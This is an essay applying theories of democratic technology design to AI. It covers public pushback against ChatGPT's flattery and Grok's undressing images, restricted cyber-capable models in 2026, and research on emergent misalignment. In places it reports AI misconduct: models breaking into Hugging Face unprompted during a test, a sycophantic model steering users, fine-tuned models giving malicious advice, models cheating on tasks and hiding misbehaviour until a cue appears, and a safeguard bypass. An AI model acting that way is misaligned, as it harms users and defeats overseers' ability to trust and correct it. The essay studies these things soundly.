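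Users and Jewish organizations started this protest, and the change protected people attacked in the posts. But removing one instruction does little to prevent another harmful one. The July episode came only two months after the company promised better controls on its prompts, which suggests that the earlier reform had not lasted.

In early 2026, people on X were asking Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs, and some of the pictures showed children. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, who could still make these harmful images. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In mid-January, X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

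Many of the women in these pictures had never used Grok. They had no subscription to cancel and no answers to rate, so their objections would not have appeared in the feedback a company normally collects from its customers. They complained publicly, and governments gave their complaints some force. This resembles the boiler case more than anything that happened to ChatGPT does. It is again unclear whether the change lasted, since Reuters journalists who tested Grok some weeks later could still get sexualized images from it.

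### The executive order on ideological bias

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral, meaning that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of a harmful ideology, and it cites Gemini's pictures of historical figures. Companies can comply partly by disclosing documents such as their system prompts and evaluations. If the government ends a contract over an uncorrected violation of these terms, the company may have to pay to remove the model.

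In December 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to put the principles into their contracts, obtain basic documentation about each model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

The state applied this pressure through its power as a customer. That doesn't automatically make it undemocratic, because boilers also became safe only after Congress acted, and some of the concern came from the public. Users from both parties have perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers to many political questions. The order still does badly on the first test. Passengers could recognize an exploding boiler whatever their politics, and Congress had a technical study of how to prevent explosions. The order left people to argue about what counts as neutral, while its own text listed one side's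 ideas as the main danger. It reduces managers' freedom to shape their models, but gives much of that freedom to officials rather than users.

It is also unclear whether the order changes any model's design. A company could disclose more documents without changing its model, or it could retrain the model everyone uses to avoid the expense of maintaining a separate one for the government. Disclosure could help people of any political opinion if the documents reached the public. A later president could revoke the order, although clauses already in contracts might last somewhat longer.

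| Case | Affected people start it | Design changes | Wider interests | Change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update withdrawn, 2025 | Partly | Old model restored, new checks promised | Yes | Depends on OpenAI |
| GPT-4o restored, 2025 | Yes, mainly subscribers | Tone settings, later | Doubtful | Access no, settings perhaps |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Partly | Yes | Probably | Probably |
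| Grok's posts, 2025 | Yes | Instruction removed | Yes | Doubtful |
| Grok's edited photographs, 2026 | Yes, with governments | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Executive order, 2025 | No | Unclear | Disputed | Until revoked |

### Customers or citizens

Doppelt argues that some of Feenberg's examples are not democratic. On his reading, Minitel users were customers who put a product to a new use, which the company then built into a more profitable product. He calls this market rationalization and contrasts it with the campaign by disabled people for ramps, which gave them the access to public life that other citizens already had. For Doppelt, a change in technology is democratic mainly because it makes people more equal, and he values the AIDS activists' success partly because it raised the standing of gay men.

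Feenberg replied that communication on a network is a technical version of free speech and assembly, so designing the network to allow it is an ethical decision. He also thinks that when managers systematically deny people the ability to change their circumstances, that ability matters in itself, for majorities as well as oppressed groups. In the AIDS case, he regards the link with gay rights as a coincidence that allowed terminally ill people to assert their interests.

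Doppelt's argument is convincing when applied to the return of GPT-4o. After some users canceled their subscriptions, OpenAI restored the model for paying users and said from the start that usage would determine how long it stayed available, much as a shop might bring back a discontinued product. Feenberg's reply has some force, because users also demanded notice of changes to something their work depended on. OpenAI promised them notice and later gave 15 days, but they gained no part in deciding when a model should be retired.

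Doppelt's standard leads to a different conclusion about Grok's edited photographs. The women in them were trying to appear in public without strangers digitally undressing them, something other people can take for granted. People were willing to pay for the feature, so the market worked against these women.

Feenberg also warns that a victory for one group can harm another. He imagines some workers winning safer equipment while others, whom nobody consulted, lose their jobs. With AI assistants, the people who complain most may be those with the time, the following or the subscription to get attention. A user whom GPT-4o had persuaded to leave a good job might not blame the model, and might even join the campaign to keep it. Feenberg admits that people can be unaware of a technology's long-term effects on them, and says that independent experts can sometimes identify their interests for them.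 Researchers who study harmful advice in real conversations partly fill that role.

### When users want what may harm them

Feenberg accepts that the public can be wrong, citing the anti-vaccination movement. He thinks a public challenge has to uncover a real problem that experts can solve. He also supports all forms of public participation as long as they respect civil rights. The civil rights condition would rule out even a popular campaign to let Grok undress strangers in photos, but not a campaign for a chatbot that praises everything, because wanting flattery violates nobody's rights.

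Feenberg could also apply another standard, from what he calls the humanistic tradition. By this standard, a good technology helps people develop their abilities, including independent judgment and responsibility for their own lives. A model that keeps telling users they are right does badly by this standard. But Feenberg sided with dying patients against the doctors who kept them out of drug trials, and a company that withdraws such a model for its users' own good is behaving rather like those doctors.

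The two cases differ in what people knew. An AIDS patient who asked for an unproven drug understood that it might not work, because the trial was meant to find that out. A user who relies on a flattering model may not know that the praise means nothing, and flattery works best on people who don't notice it. This is a reason to tell users about the problem before deciding for them, and OpenAI did promise to list the known limitations of its updates. It is a weaker reason to take the model away from people who have read the warning and still want it. Some may be like smokers who know the risks, and others may just find the newer model unpleasant.

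Doppelt also raises a difficulty about property. Managers can claim the right to design a product because they act for its owners, even if they have no special expertise. Feenberg answers that businesses rarely rely on ownership alone when public safety is at stake. They usually argue that their freedom is also good for the public. OpenAI's account of the April update fits this description. The company appealed to the public's interest by saying that it builds its models for its users, but kept the decision for itself by adding that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

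Other critics think that Feenberg divides the world too sharply into managers and the public. The April case gives them some support, because OpenAI's own testers were the first to notice a problem. Feenberg replies that dialogue between experts and the public does not remove differences in power. The April case supports him too, because the testers could express their doubts but managers could launch the model anyway.

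Public pressure also tends to come late. Feenberg observes that people almost always object to a technology after its release, which is why value sensitive design tries to involve them earlier. Congress took decades to make steamboats safer, while OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within a few days. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and restoring the old version could not undo what any of them had already done on the flattering model's advice.

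## Whether aligned AI requires centralized authority

Feenberg's hopes for redesign assume that a technology can work under more than one arrangement of authority. Builders could have made the parkway bridges higher, but Winner thought that "inherently political technologies" leave much less choice. If safe AI models are among them, public pressure might change how companies use their control over models but could not spread that control much more widely.

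### Required or only compatible

Winner's main example of this kind of argument is an 1872 essay by Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority. Engels asked them to imagine that the revolution had happened and workers owned the cotton mills. The cotton would still have to pass through several operations in different rooms, the steam engine would set the pace, and production would stop if workers ignored the schedule. He concluded that a big factory's machinery was "much more despotic" than the small capitalists who employed workers. Winner points out that Marx argued nearly the opposite in *Capital*, where he expected modern machinery to make the old hierarchy of labor obsolete.

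A technology requires a social arrangement if it can't work without one, as a car can't run without wheels. Winner means practical necessity, since people can imagine a mill without discipline even if it would produce little thread. A technology is only strongly compatible with an arrangement if it suits that arrangement better than others. Supporters of solar power said that it suited local democracy because communities could understand and run their own panels, but they didn't claim that panels would fail under a dictator. Winner also separates conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. The claims he discusses fit into a grid:

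| | Inside the technical system | In the surrounding society |
|---|---|---|
| Required | A strict chain of command for the atom bomb | A totalitarian state for safe reliance on nuclear power, as the environmentalist Denis Hayes feared |
| Strongly compatible | Central management of railroads and refineries | Local democracy with solar power |

Winner fully accepts only the claim that the atomic bomb requires a hierarchy, and even there a democracy can try to keep that hierarchy from spreading to the rest of public life. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that railroads also required large organizations of professional managers, because family firms mostly couldn't coordinate trains, track and repairs over long distances. Winner agrees that such systems suit central management but leaves open whether they need it, and he mentions worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as a possible alternative.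 He asks whether central management comes from properties of the technology that are hard to change or from a group that imposed it for its own purposes.

Winner also worried about how people argue once a system is running. In the 1970s the nuclear industry was considering replacing scarce uranium with plutonium from used reactor fuel. Terrorists might steal the plutonium, so governments might want to protect it with background checks, wiretaps and informers. The legal scholar Russell Ayres predicted that once the risk of theft became real, the case for infringing people's rights would "seem compelling". Winner saw a general pattern in which someone appeals to liberty or equality, others reply that this is no way to run a railroad, and the moral argument ends before anyone has checked whether the system really needs what its managers say it does.

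### Whether preference tuning needs an owner

One could make an argument like Engels's about preference tuning. A tuned model has one set of learned parameters, so somebody has to set its target, instruct the raters and choose a rule for combining their judgments. By this reasoning, a cooperative that took over OpenAI would end up directing raters much as OpenAI does.

This is partly right, since a training run needs a score to maximize and β has the same effect on a minority whoever owns the computers. But a mill stops if its workers can't agree on a schedule, whereas developers can fit a reward model to raters' conflicting judgments and keep the conflict as information. Companies have also differed in how closely they direct raters, as InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 project show.

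People outside a company can also set the target for alignment. In OpenAssistant, a project whose data appeared in 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages, and the organizers used them to tune models that others had pretrained. For Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. Both projects still relied on authority. OpenAssistant's organizers wrote the guidelines. Anthropic's staff turned the public's statements into principles suitable for training, and the company kept the model. Opening the work to everyone also did not make OpenAssistant's raters representative, since the volunteers were mostly young men.

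Preference tuning requires someone to decide what each model is tuned toward, but it doesn't have to be a central owner. The method is strongly compatible with central ownership, though, largely because few organizations can afford pretraining. A volunteer group that tunes a released model still depends on whoever trained and released it.

Funding may also explain why the field developed as it did. An essay in Boston Review (2024) quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as saying that American AI would have developed much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade scientists from other fields on advisory committees. Military funding let them bypass those committees. The essay argues that early AI suited military and corporate sponsors because they wanted efficiency and tighter hierarchical control. On this account, people imposed some of the centralization,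 and it wasn't a technical necessity. But McCarthy was describing a period long before preference tuning, so his remark doesn't show what today's methods need.

A fair test would give communities the same base model and budget as a company. If several communities still failed to produce a usable assistant, that would support Engels's argument. If a cooperative kept a popular assistant up to date for years, that would count against even the claim that aligned AI is strongly compatible with centralized authority. OpenAssistant can't settle the question because its organizers closed it in 2023.

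### Restricted models in 2026

A second argument for central authority is that very capable models could be dangerous, so their developers must keep the weights (the learned parameters) private, limit who can use the strongest capabilities, and accept state oversight. In 2026 companies and governments acted on all three.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra found and used two others that had been unknown. OpenAI planned to release the model but limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, then extend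 it to more people who defend systems.

OpenAI said its safeguards were needed because criminals might use Astra to attack systems, or the model might attack them unprompted. Something like an unprompted attack had already happened in the summer, when other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. That gives the company a commercial interest in deciding which defenders get the best tools, although restricting Astra also means turning away customers who would pay for it now.

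Anthropic had split access differently in June, when it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, but filters passed requests about cyberattacks, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic explained that the same question can come from someone protecting a system or someone attacking it. It also wanted to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, because the competitor might then release those abilities without safeguards. Preventing distillation also protects Anthropic's business.

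Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so the weights don't determine what each customer may do. Anthropic sets those limits, and it changed them within three months. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that ordinary users may look for software flaws, though not write attacks that exploit them, and that the biology safeguards now interrupt 85% fewer harmless elementary and medical questions. Where to set the limits is therefore a flexible design choice, but enforcing any limits requires someone to keep control of the weights, because people who have their own copy can run it without the filters.

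The June release also included a measure that resembles the plutonium case. Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log each time a person viewed it. Customers objected, and in September the company announced a system in which businesses store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Until the system was ready, eligible businesses could have Anthropic retain none of their data. Some monitoring may still be necessary, but central storage by Anthropic was evidently less necessary than it had seemed in June.

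### The government steps in

On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon.

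The government lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show officials their strongest models before release, but Lutnick said his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds more like licensing.

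Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. This proposal is a reasonable answer to an appeal to necessity, because it would let others check the claimed danger before the state acts on it. The proposal also comes from a company with an interest in getting its product back on sale.

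CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The comparison may be apt for the damage a model could do, but it supports central control less well because these models, unlike nuclear weapons, have uses in many people's daily work. For example, people who maintain hospital or bank software could use a model like Mythos to find flaws before criminals do.

According to Sobhan, European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access to AI models a "kill switch". That power depends on closed weights. A government can stop a closed model within hours by ordering one company to shut it off, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. People will see this as a reason for or against closed weights depending on whether they fear a dangerous model or the government.

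### Open weights a few months behind

Keeping a model's weights closed protects the public only if comparable models aren't freely available. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The lag is longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as closed models from six to seven months earlier.

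If that lag holds, an open-weight model would reach Astra's level in about March or April 2027. This estimate is rough because an index averages many tasks, so an open model could match Astra's overall score without matching its ability to break into hardened systems. Still, it suggests that restricting Astra gives defenders only a temporary head start, which they would need to use to repair the flaws that the restricted model finds. To make the protection last, governments would have to control every capable developer, including those abroad. Imposing a requirement on developers worldwide needs a much stronger argument than imposing it within one company.

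Some developers outside the United States have begun restricting their models too. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights, and that China's commerce ministry drafted a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Such different governments might adopt similar controls because the technology requires them, but either commercial or strategic motives could produce the same pattern without any practical necessity. Alibaba can charge for a model that people can't download, and an analyst quoted in the article thinks Beijing increasingly treats these capabilities as strategic assets.

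Other Chinese companies found alternatives to withholding a model. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive abilities before release, and Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights. These reductions may not last, since users can retrain a model they have downloaded.

Open weights do not automatically make AI democratic. Winner warned supporters of renewable energy that its social effects would depend on the hardware chosen and the institutions people built around it. Running a large open model takes expensive computers, and the developer has already chosen its default behavior. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that the most popular open models come from Chinese firms subject to Beijing's content rules. Users can modify these models, but many will probably keep the defaults.

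### Central control as protection and as danger

Supporters of central control point out that developers can't monitor a model, ban its users or withdraw it once they have published it. Anthropic executive Guillaume Princen said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise holds that developers lose control once they publish the weights, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right points. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. This doesn't establish how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

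The security researcher Saxe (2026) thinks that restrictions make people less safe. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He expects serious attackers to avoid closed models anyway, because companies monitor them, and to remove the safeguards from open ones. He would make strong closed models widely available with monitoring, and release more open ones. His argument depends on defenders adopting the tools quickly, but a small hospital may take months to install a patch that an attacker can study in a day.

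The attack on Hugging Face gives him some support. The attacking models belonged to a company that kept its weights closed, and Cybernews reports that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones. Later events are harder to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical software flaws that came to light in October 2026 and sees it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. He also thinks the strain on security teams may be a sign that the system is working. Once a flaw is disclosed, somebody can repair it, so the number of disclosures doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gained more.

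Other critics see the main danger as political. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that limits on open models threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security, because top-down control could let a government interfere with access to information. The June order makes this fear easier to understand, although officials justified it on security grounds and lifted it within three weeks. The institute's claim that the security risk is smaller is less convincing, since both risks depend on how capable the models become.

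Strict control inside the laboratory has the best claim to be a requirement. In August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. A public laboratory or a cooperative that trained a similar model would need comparable measures, just as any government needs a chain of command for its bombs. The three broader claims are less certain:

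| Claim about the most capable models | Verdict | Evidence for a requirement | Evidence against a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights must stay closed | Unproven | Open models cause serious attacks that monitoring would have stopped | Open models reach Astra's level without much more damage |
| Only vetted users may have the strongest capabilities | Strongly compatible, perhaps required for some months | Wider access helps attackers more than defenders | Defenders without access suffer more than the restrictions prevent |
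| The state must oversee releases | Strongly compatible, unproven as a requirement | Official testers repeatedly find dangers that others miss | Independent private testers do equally well |

Before Fable 5's release, outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general method of defeating its safeguards and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress toward one in a brief test, according to Anthropic. This is a little evidence for giving government testers early access, but testing a model is a more limited power than ordering a company to withdraw it.

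### Shared control of closed models

Weights can be kept secret under different arrangements for deciding how a model behaves. A public laboratory could hold them, or a company could hold them while a representative group chose the model's principles and a regulator decided who qualified for restricted access. Democracies already keep nuclear weapons under strict military command with elected leaders at the top. Collective Constitutional AI tried public input on a model's principles, but only for a single model and with Anthropic still in charge.

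The Manhattan Institute proposes a compromise in which companies would get the permission they want under competition law to cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would keep the newest capabilities closed only temporarily. The results would depend largely on who carried out the evaluations and how much risk they accepted.

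Winner remarks that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but a ship parked at the dock needs only a caretaker. Similarly, an AI model may need central control for some uses but not for others. Astra's ability to break into protected systems is a reason for someone to control that ability, but it doesn't show that OpenAI alone should decide how Astra advises a man about his father's unpaid loan. A company could restrict the writing of cyberattacks and still let other people choose the assistant's defaults on family life or politics. If it refuses on security grounds, it should have to explain how those defaults are related to hacking.

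## What differs when behavior is learned and not built

Experiments on language models since 2025 give several reasons to doubt that designers can set a model's learned behavior and expect it to stay as they set it. Older theories of technology assume that a property designers put into a thing stays there until somebody rebuilds it, as an overpass keeps the height its engineers chose. The argument over who should control a model similarly assumes that whoever controls it can decide how it behaves.

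### Dispositions that nobody chose

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The tuned model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

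Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight questions the team had selected and 6% of answers to 48 questions it had preregistered. The lower figure is safer to quote. Neither rate applies to everyday use, because the questions were meant to bring out bad behavior.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the flawed code nearly identical but had users request it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, which suggests that the model had responded to what the code implied about its author.

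Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on wrong answers had much the same effect on a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

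The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, when another model rewarded wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the malicious behavior could not have come from imitating examples. Wang and colleagues infer that the model may already have had an internal representation of such behavior, which training only needed to strengthen. However, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but showed no broad misalignment on the same test.

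To look for that representation, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains who would give bad advice, and that training on bad advice strengthens the imitation of villains, which leads to other harmful behavior as well.

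Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Nadaf found a related structure in a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size had no effect. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it removed more than the unwanted part. Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been tuned as an assistant, and so could not tell whether the structure came from pretraining.

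The evidence on the security-course control has weakened. In Nadaf's own runs, models trained on plain flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Models may still respond to implied intent, since Nadaf found a small difference in the expected direction at the first step of training, though it did not show in the answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that the misalignment is uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear.

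In all these experiments somebody deliberately chose bad training material, so a critic could say it is no surprise that the models turned out bad. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) answers that objection with ordinary commercial models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. When a worried parent wrote that they had locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 could treat the message as a riddle.

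Murray and colleagues think such behavior comes from the way developers assemble training data, in batches that each teach one skill. If the requests in a programming batch are unusually formal, a model may learn to respond to formal language with code. They checked this with Tülu 3, whose developers published all its training data, and traced many of its failures to accidental patterns of this kind. Their program searched specifically for failures, so its results do not show how often users encounter them. The failures were not flukes, however, because most of the prompts still produced them fairly often after rewording.

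Winner allowed for unintended effects, but the tomato harvester he discussed worked as its engineers had designed it to, and the unplanned effects were in the farm economy. In models that learn their behavior, the unplanned part is the behavior itself, so a developer can be wrong about what it has made before anyone uses it.

### Changing one value moves others

Improving one property of an ordinary object can worsen another, but an engineer can calculate the tradeoff before building anything, such as how much thicker boiler walls will add to the cost. Nobody can yet calculate such tradeoffs in advance for a model's values.

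In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to map the connections between values. They gave two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, a questionnaire on 17 values and scored each answer as for a value, against it or neutral. They then steered the models, either with a prompt that assigned a role, such as a female energy manager with a certain personality type, or by strengthening a single internal feature a hundredfold. An algorithm used about 2,500 sets of answers to infer which values influence which others, and drew the result as a graph.

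The team tested the graph on new roles and new questions. If steering changed one value, the graph said which others should change with it:

| Model and method | Expected changes that occurred | Unexpected changes that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompt | 69% | 56% |
| Gemma, internal feature | 57% | 51% |
| Llama, role prompt | 57% | 47% |
| Llama, internal feature | 74% | 46% |

Steering had side effects. A role prompt changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while an internal feature changed only about four in either model. The graph was less useful for predicting these side effects. With internal features in Gemma, a value predicted to stay the same was almost as likely to change as one predicted to change. The measure also counts any change in a value's score, however small, and some scores rested on as few as six or seven questions, so one different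 answer could count as a change.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values have a different structure from human ones. They compared their graph with one that GPT-4o generated from the work of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist who arranged ten basic human values in a circle according to which fit together and which conflict. The comparison includes no data from people. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite, that the relations in Schwartz's circle reappear inside the models it studied. Both findings can be true, because Han's team compared internal representations and Kang's team observed how answers changed. A model may represent tradition and conformity as similar even if steering it doesn't change both together.

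Under either reading, developers who tune an assistant to be more cautious have to measure its honesty and its respect for users' choices again, even though they didn't mean to change either.

### Easy to change, hard to change completely

A language model seems to be a counterexample to Winner's claim that early choices soon become fixed, since one sentence can change how it behaves.

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, measured how much a prompt can change the values a model expresses. They asked a model to continue 1,000 short dialogues, first with a plain instruction and then with an instruction to express one of Schwartz's ten values. A classifier judged whether the value was present. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The gain was largest for self-direction (0.39 to 0.85) and smallest for conformity (0.44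 to 0.54). They used an older model whose makers had left out the usual moral guardrails, which may have made it easier to steer, and their classifier was only moderately accurate.

A prompted value is not quite the same thing as a trained one. Han and colleagues compared the two inside several models, using 26,334 real user requests. For each value, they computed a direction in the model's internal activity:

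direction = average activity when an answer expresses the value − average activity when it does not

The researchers derived a direction for the value twice, once with no special instruction and once with a prompt telling the model to prioritize the value. The two directions overlapped, and adding either one to the model's activity made it express the value more. The part found only in the prompted direction also made the model more obedient in general, even on unrelated tasks such as translation. The part found only in the unprompted direction made its wording more varied. So a bank that tells its assistant to value security may make it somewhat more compliant as well as more focused on security.

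Further training can change a model quickly too. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on flawed code and trained it on correct code. After 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Good behavior is just as easy to disturb. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o that already had OpenAI's safety training, and 6,000 narrow examples undid part of that training's effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned a model became through fine-tuning, but it gave some protection in reinforcement learning.

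Later work casts doubt on how complete such repairs are. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models that seemed to have recovered, adding to the questions harmless cues that resembled the original bad examples. Models misbehaved again when a cue was present, even after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Mixing good examples with the bad ones gave similar results. When a fifth of the training examples contained flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when they came with a cue. The GPT-4.1 model trained on the security-course version had appeared safe in earlier tests, but it also gave misaligned answers when a cue was present.

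Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add a statement to the training examples that the bad behavior is acceptable there. They hope this will keep the model from taking the behavior as a sign of bad character. Anthropic has used the technique to train its models. Dubiński and colleagues found that it works on standard questions but leaves some conditional misalignment, though less when the model trains on its own answers or on written-out reasoning.

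*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same protection by training a model on invented documents, to make it believe that exploiting a flawed reward is compatible with being aligned. The model defended this belief under hostile questioning and in debate, but it still became misaligned when it learned to exploit its reward. A model's claims about its conduct can evidently differ from the disposition that governs that conduct.

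Winner's claim therefore holds only in part. A developer can change how a model usually behaves within days and at little cost. But some of what the model learned earlier may remain, and nobody may notice until a user phrases a question in a certain way. Murray and colleagues likewise found that many accidental patterns from Tülu 3's example conversations survived its later reinforcement learning. These experiments mostly used small, artificial datasets, and a large company's training is longer and more varied. But bad examples that slip into such training will also be a small share of the data, and Dubiński and colleagues found that standard tests detect no problem in that situation.

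### Inferring what nobody can read

Pitt found only numbers in his drawing of an overpass, but he could read them. A language model has billions of learned parameters, and inspecting them one by one does not show whether the model flatters its users. So people have to infer its values from its answers or measurements of its internal activity.

Answers are the more direct evidence, but a clean result applies only to the kinds of question that testers asked. The conditional models, for example, passed every standard test. Scoring can also be unreliable. Nadaf used a language model as a judge and found that the judge gave only about ten different scores on a scale of 0 to 100, so a cutoff at 30 mostly measured how often the judge wrote one particular number.

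Internal measurements can detect changes that a test misses. When Wang and colleagues made 5% of a training set malicious, their test still measured 0% misalignment, but the toxic persona feature had already become more active. The feature also separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from every aligned one. They had found it by studying models they knew to be misaligned, however, which makes this result less impressive. They acknowledge that theirs was an easy case and that a real audit would have to look for problems nobody had described yet. In a partial trial without the test questions, the relevant features were still among the 100, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most.

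These methods partly challenge Pitt's argument. Researchers can locate a feature inside a model, strengthen it and watch the model's behavior change as they predicted. Nobody can do anything comparable with the bricks of an overpass. Pitt could reply that a feature doesn't endorse anything and that "toxic persona" is a name people chose after reading the texts that activate it. That reply protects his definition of a value, but it gives much less support to his claim that talk of values in artifacts is only metaphorical, since the feature has measurable effects whatever anyone calls it.

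### Bridges, feeds and frozen weights

If learned systems are this changeable, they may not have politics in the way a bridge does. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) argues for this conclusion by drawing on Hannah Arendt. Arendt thought that made things hold a common world together by standing between people, as a table both joins and separates those who sit around it. Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that things can do this only because they last. A bridge that discriminates does so in the same way for years, and because it is permanent, people can also point to it and argue about what it means.

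Longo and Coeckelbergh claim that social media algorithms lack this stability. TikTok's main feed, for example, adjusts to what each user watches, then adjusts again based on the user's response. There is no finished product separate from the process of making it, so what people share is an unstable process. Longo and Coeckelbergh think this makes such systems political in a different, indeterminate way. They recognize that platforms also have durable parts, such as moderation policies and the basic actions a platform allows, and that other scholars compare algorithms directly with Moses's bridges, but they argue that the constant adjustment matters more politically. They support this with philosophical argument and earlier studies of platforms, and do not measure the relative influence of the durable parts and the constant adjustment.

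Part of the argument does not apply to language models, because it depends on the assumption that a system that learns from data is also continually adjusted. An assistant usually learns during training, and then its weights stay the same until the company releases another version, so a conversation today does not change the model for the next user. In this respect the model is more like a bridge than a feed. This is even more true of a downloaded copy, which will behave the same way as long as nobody changes it or its settings.

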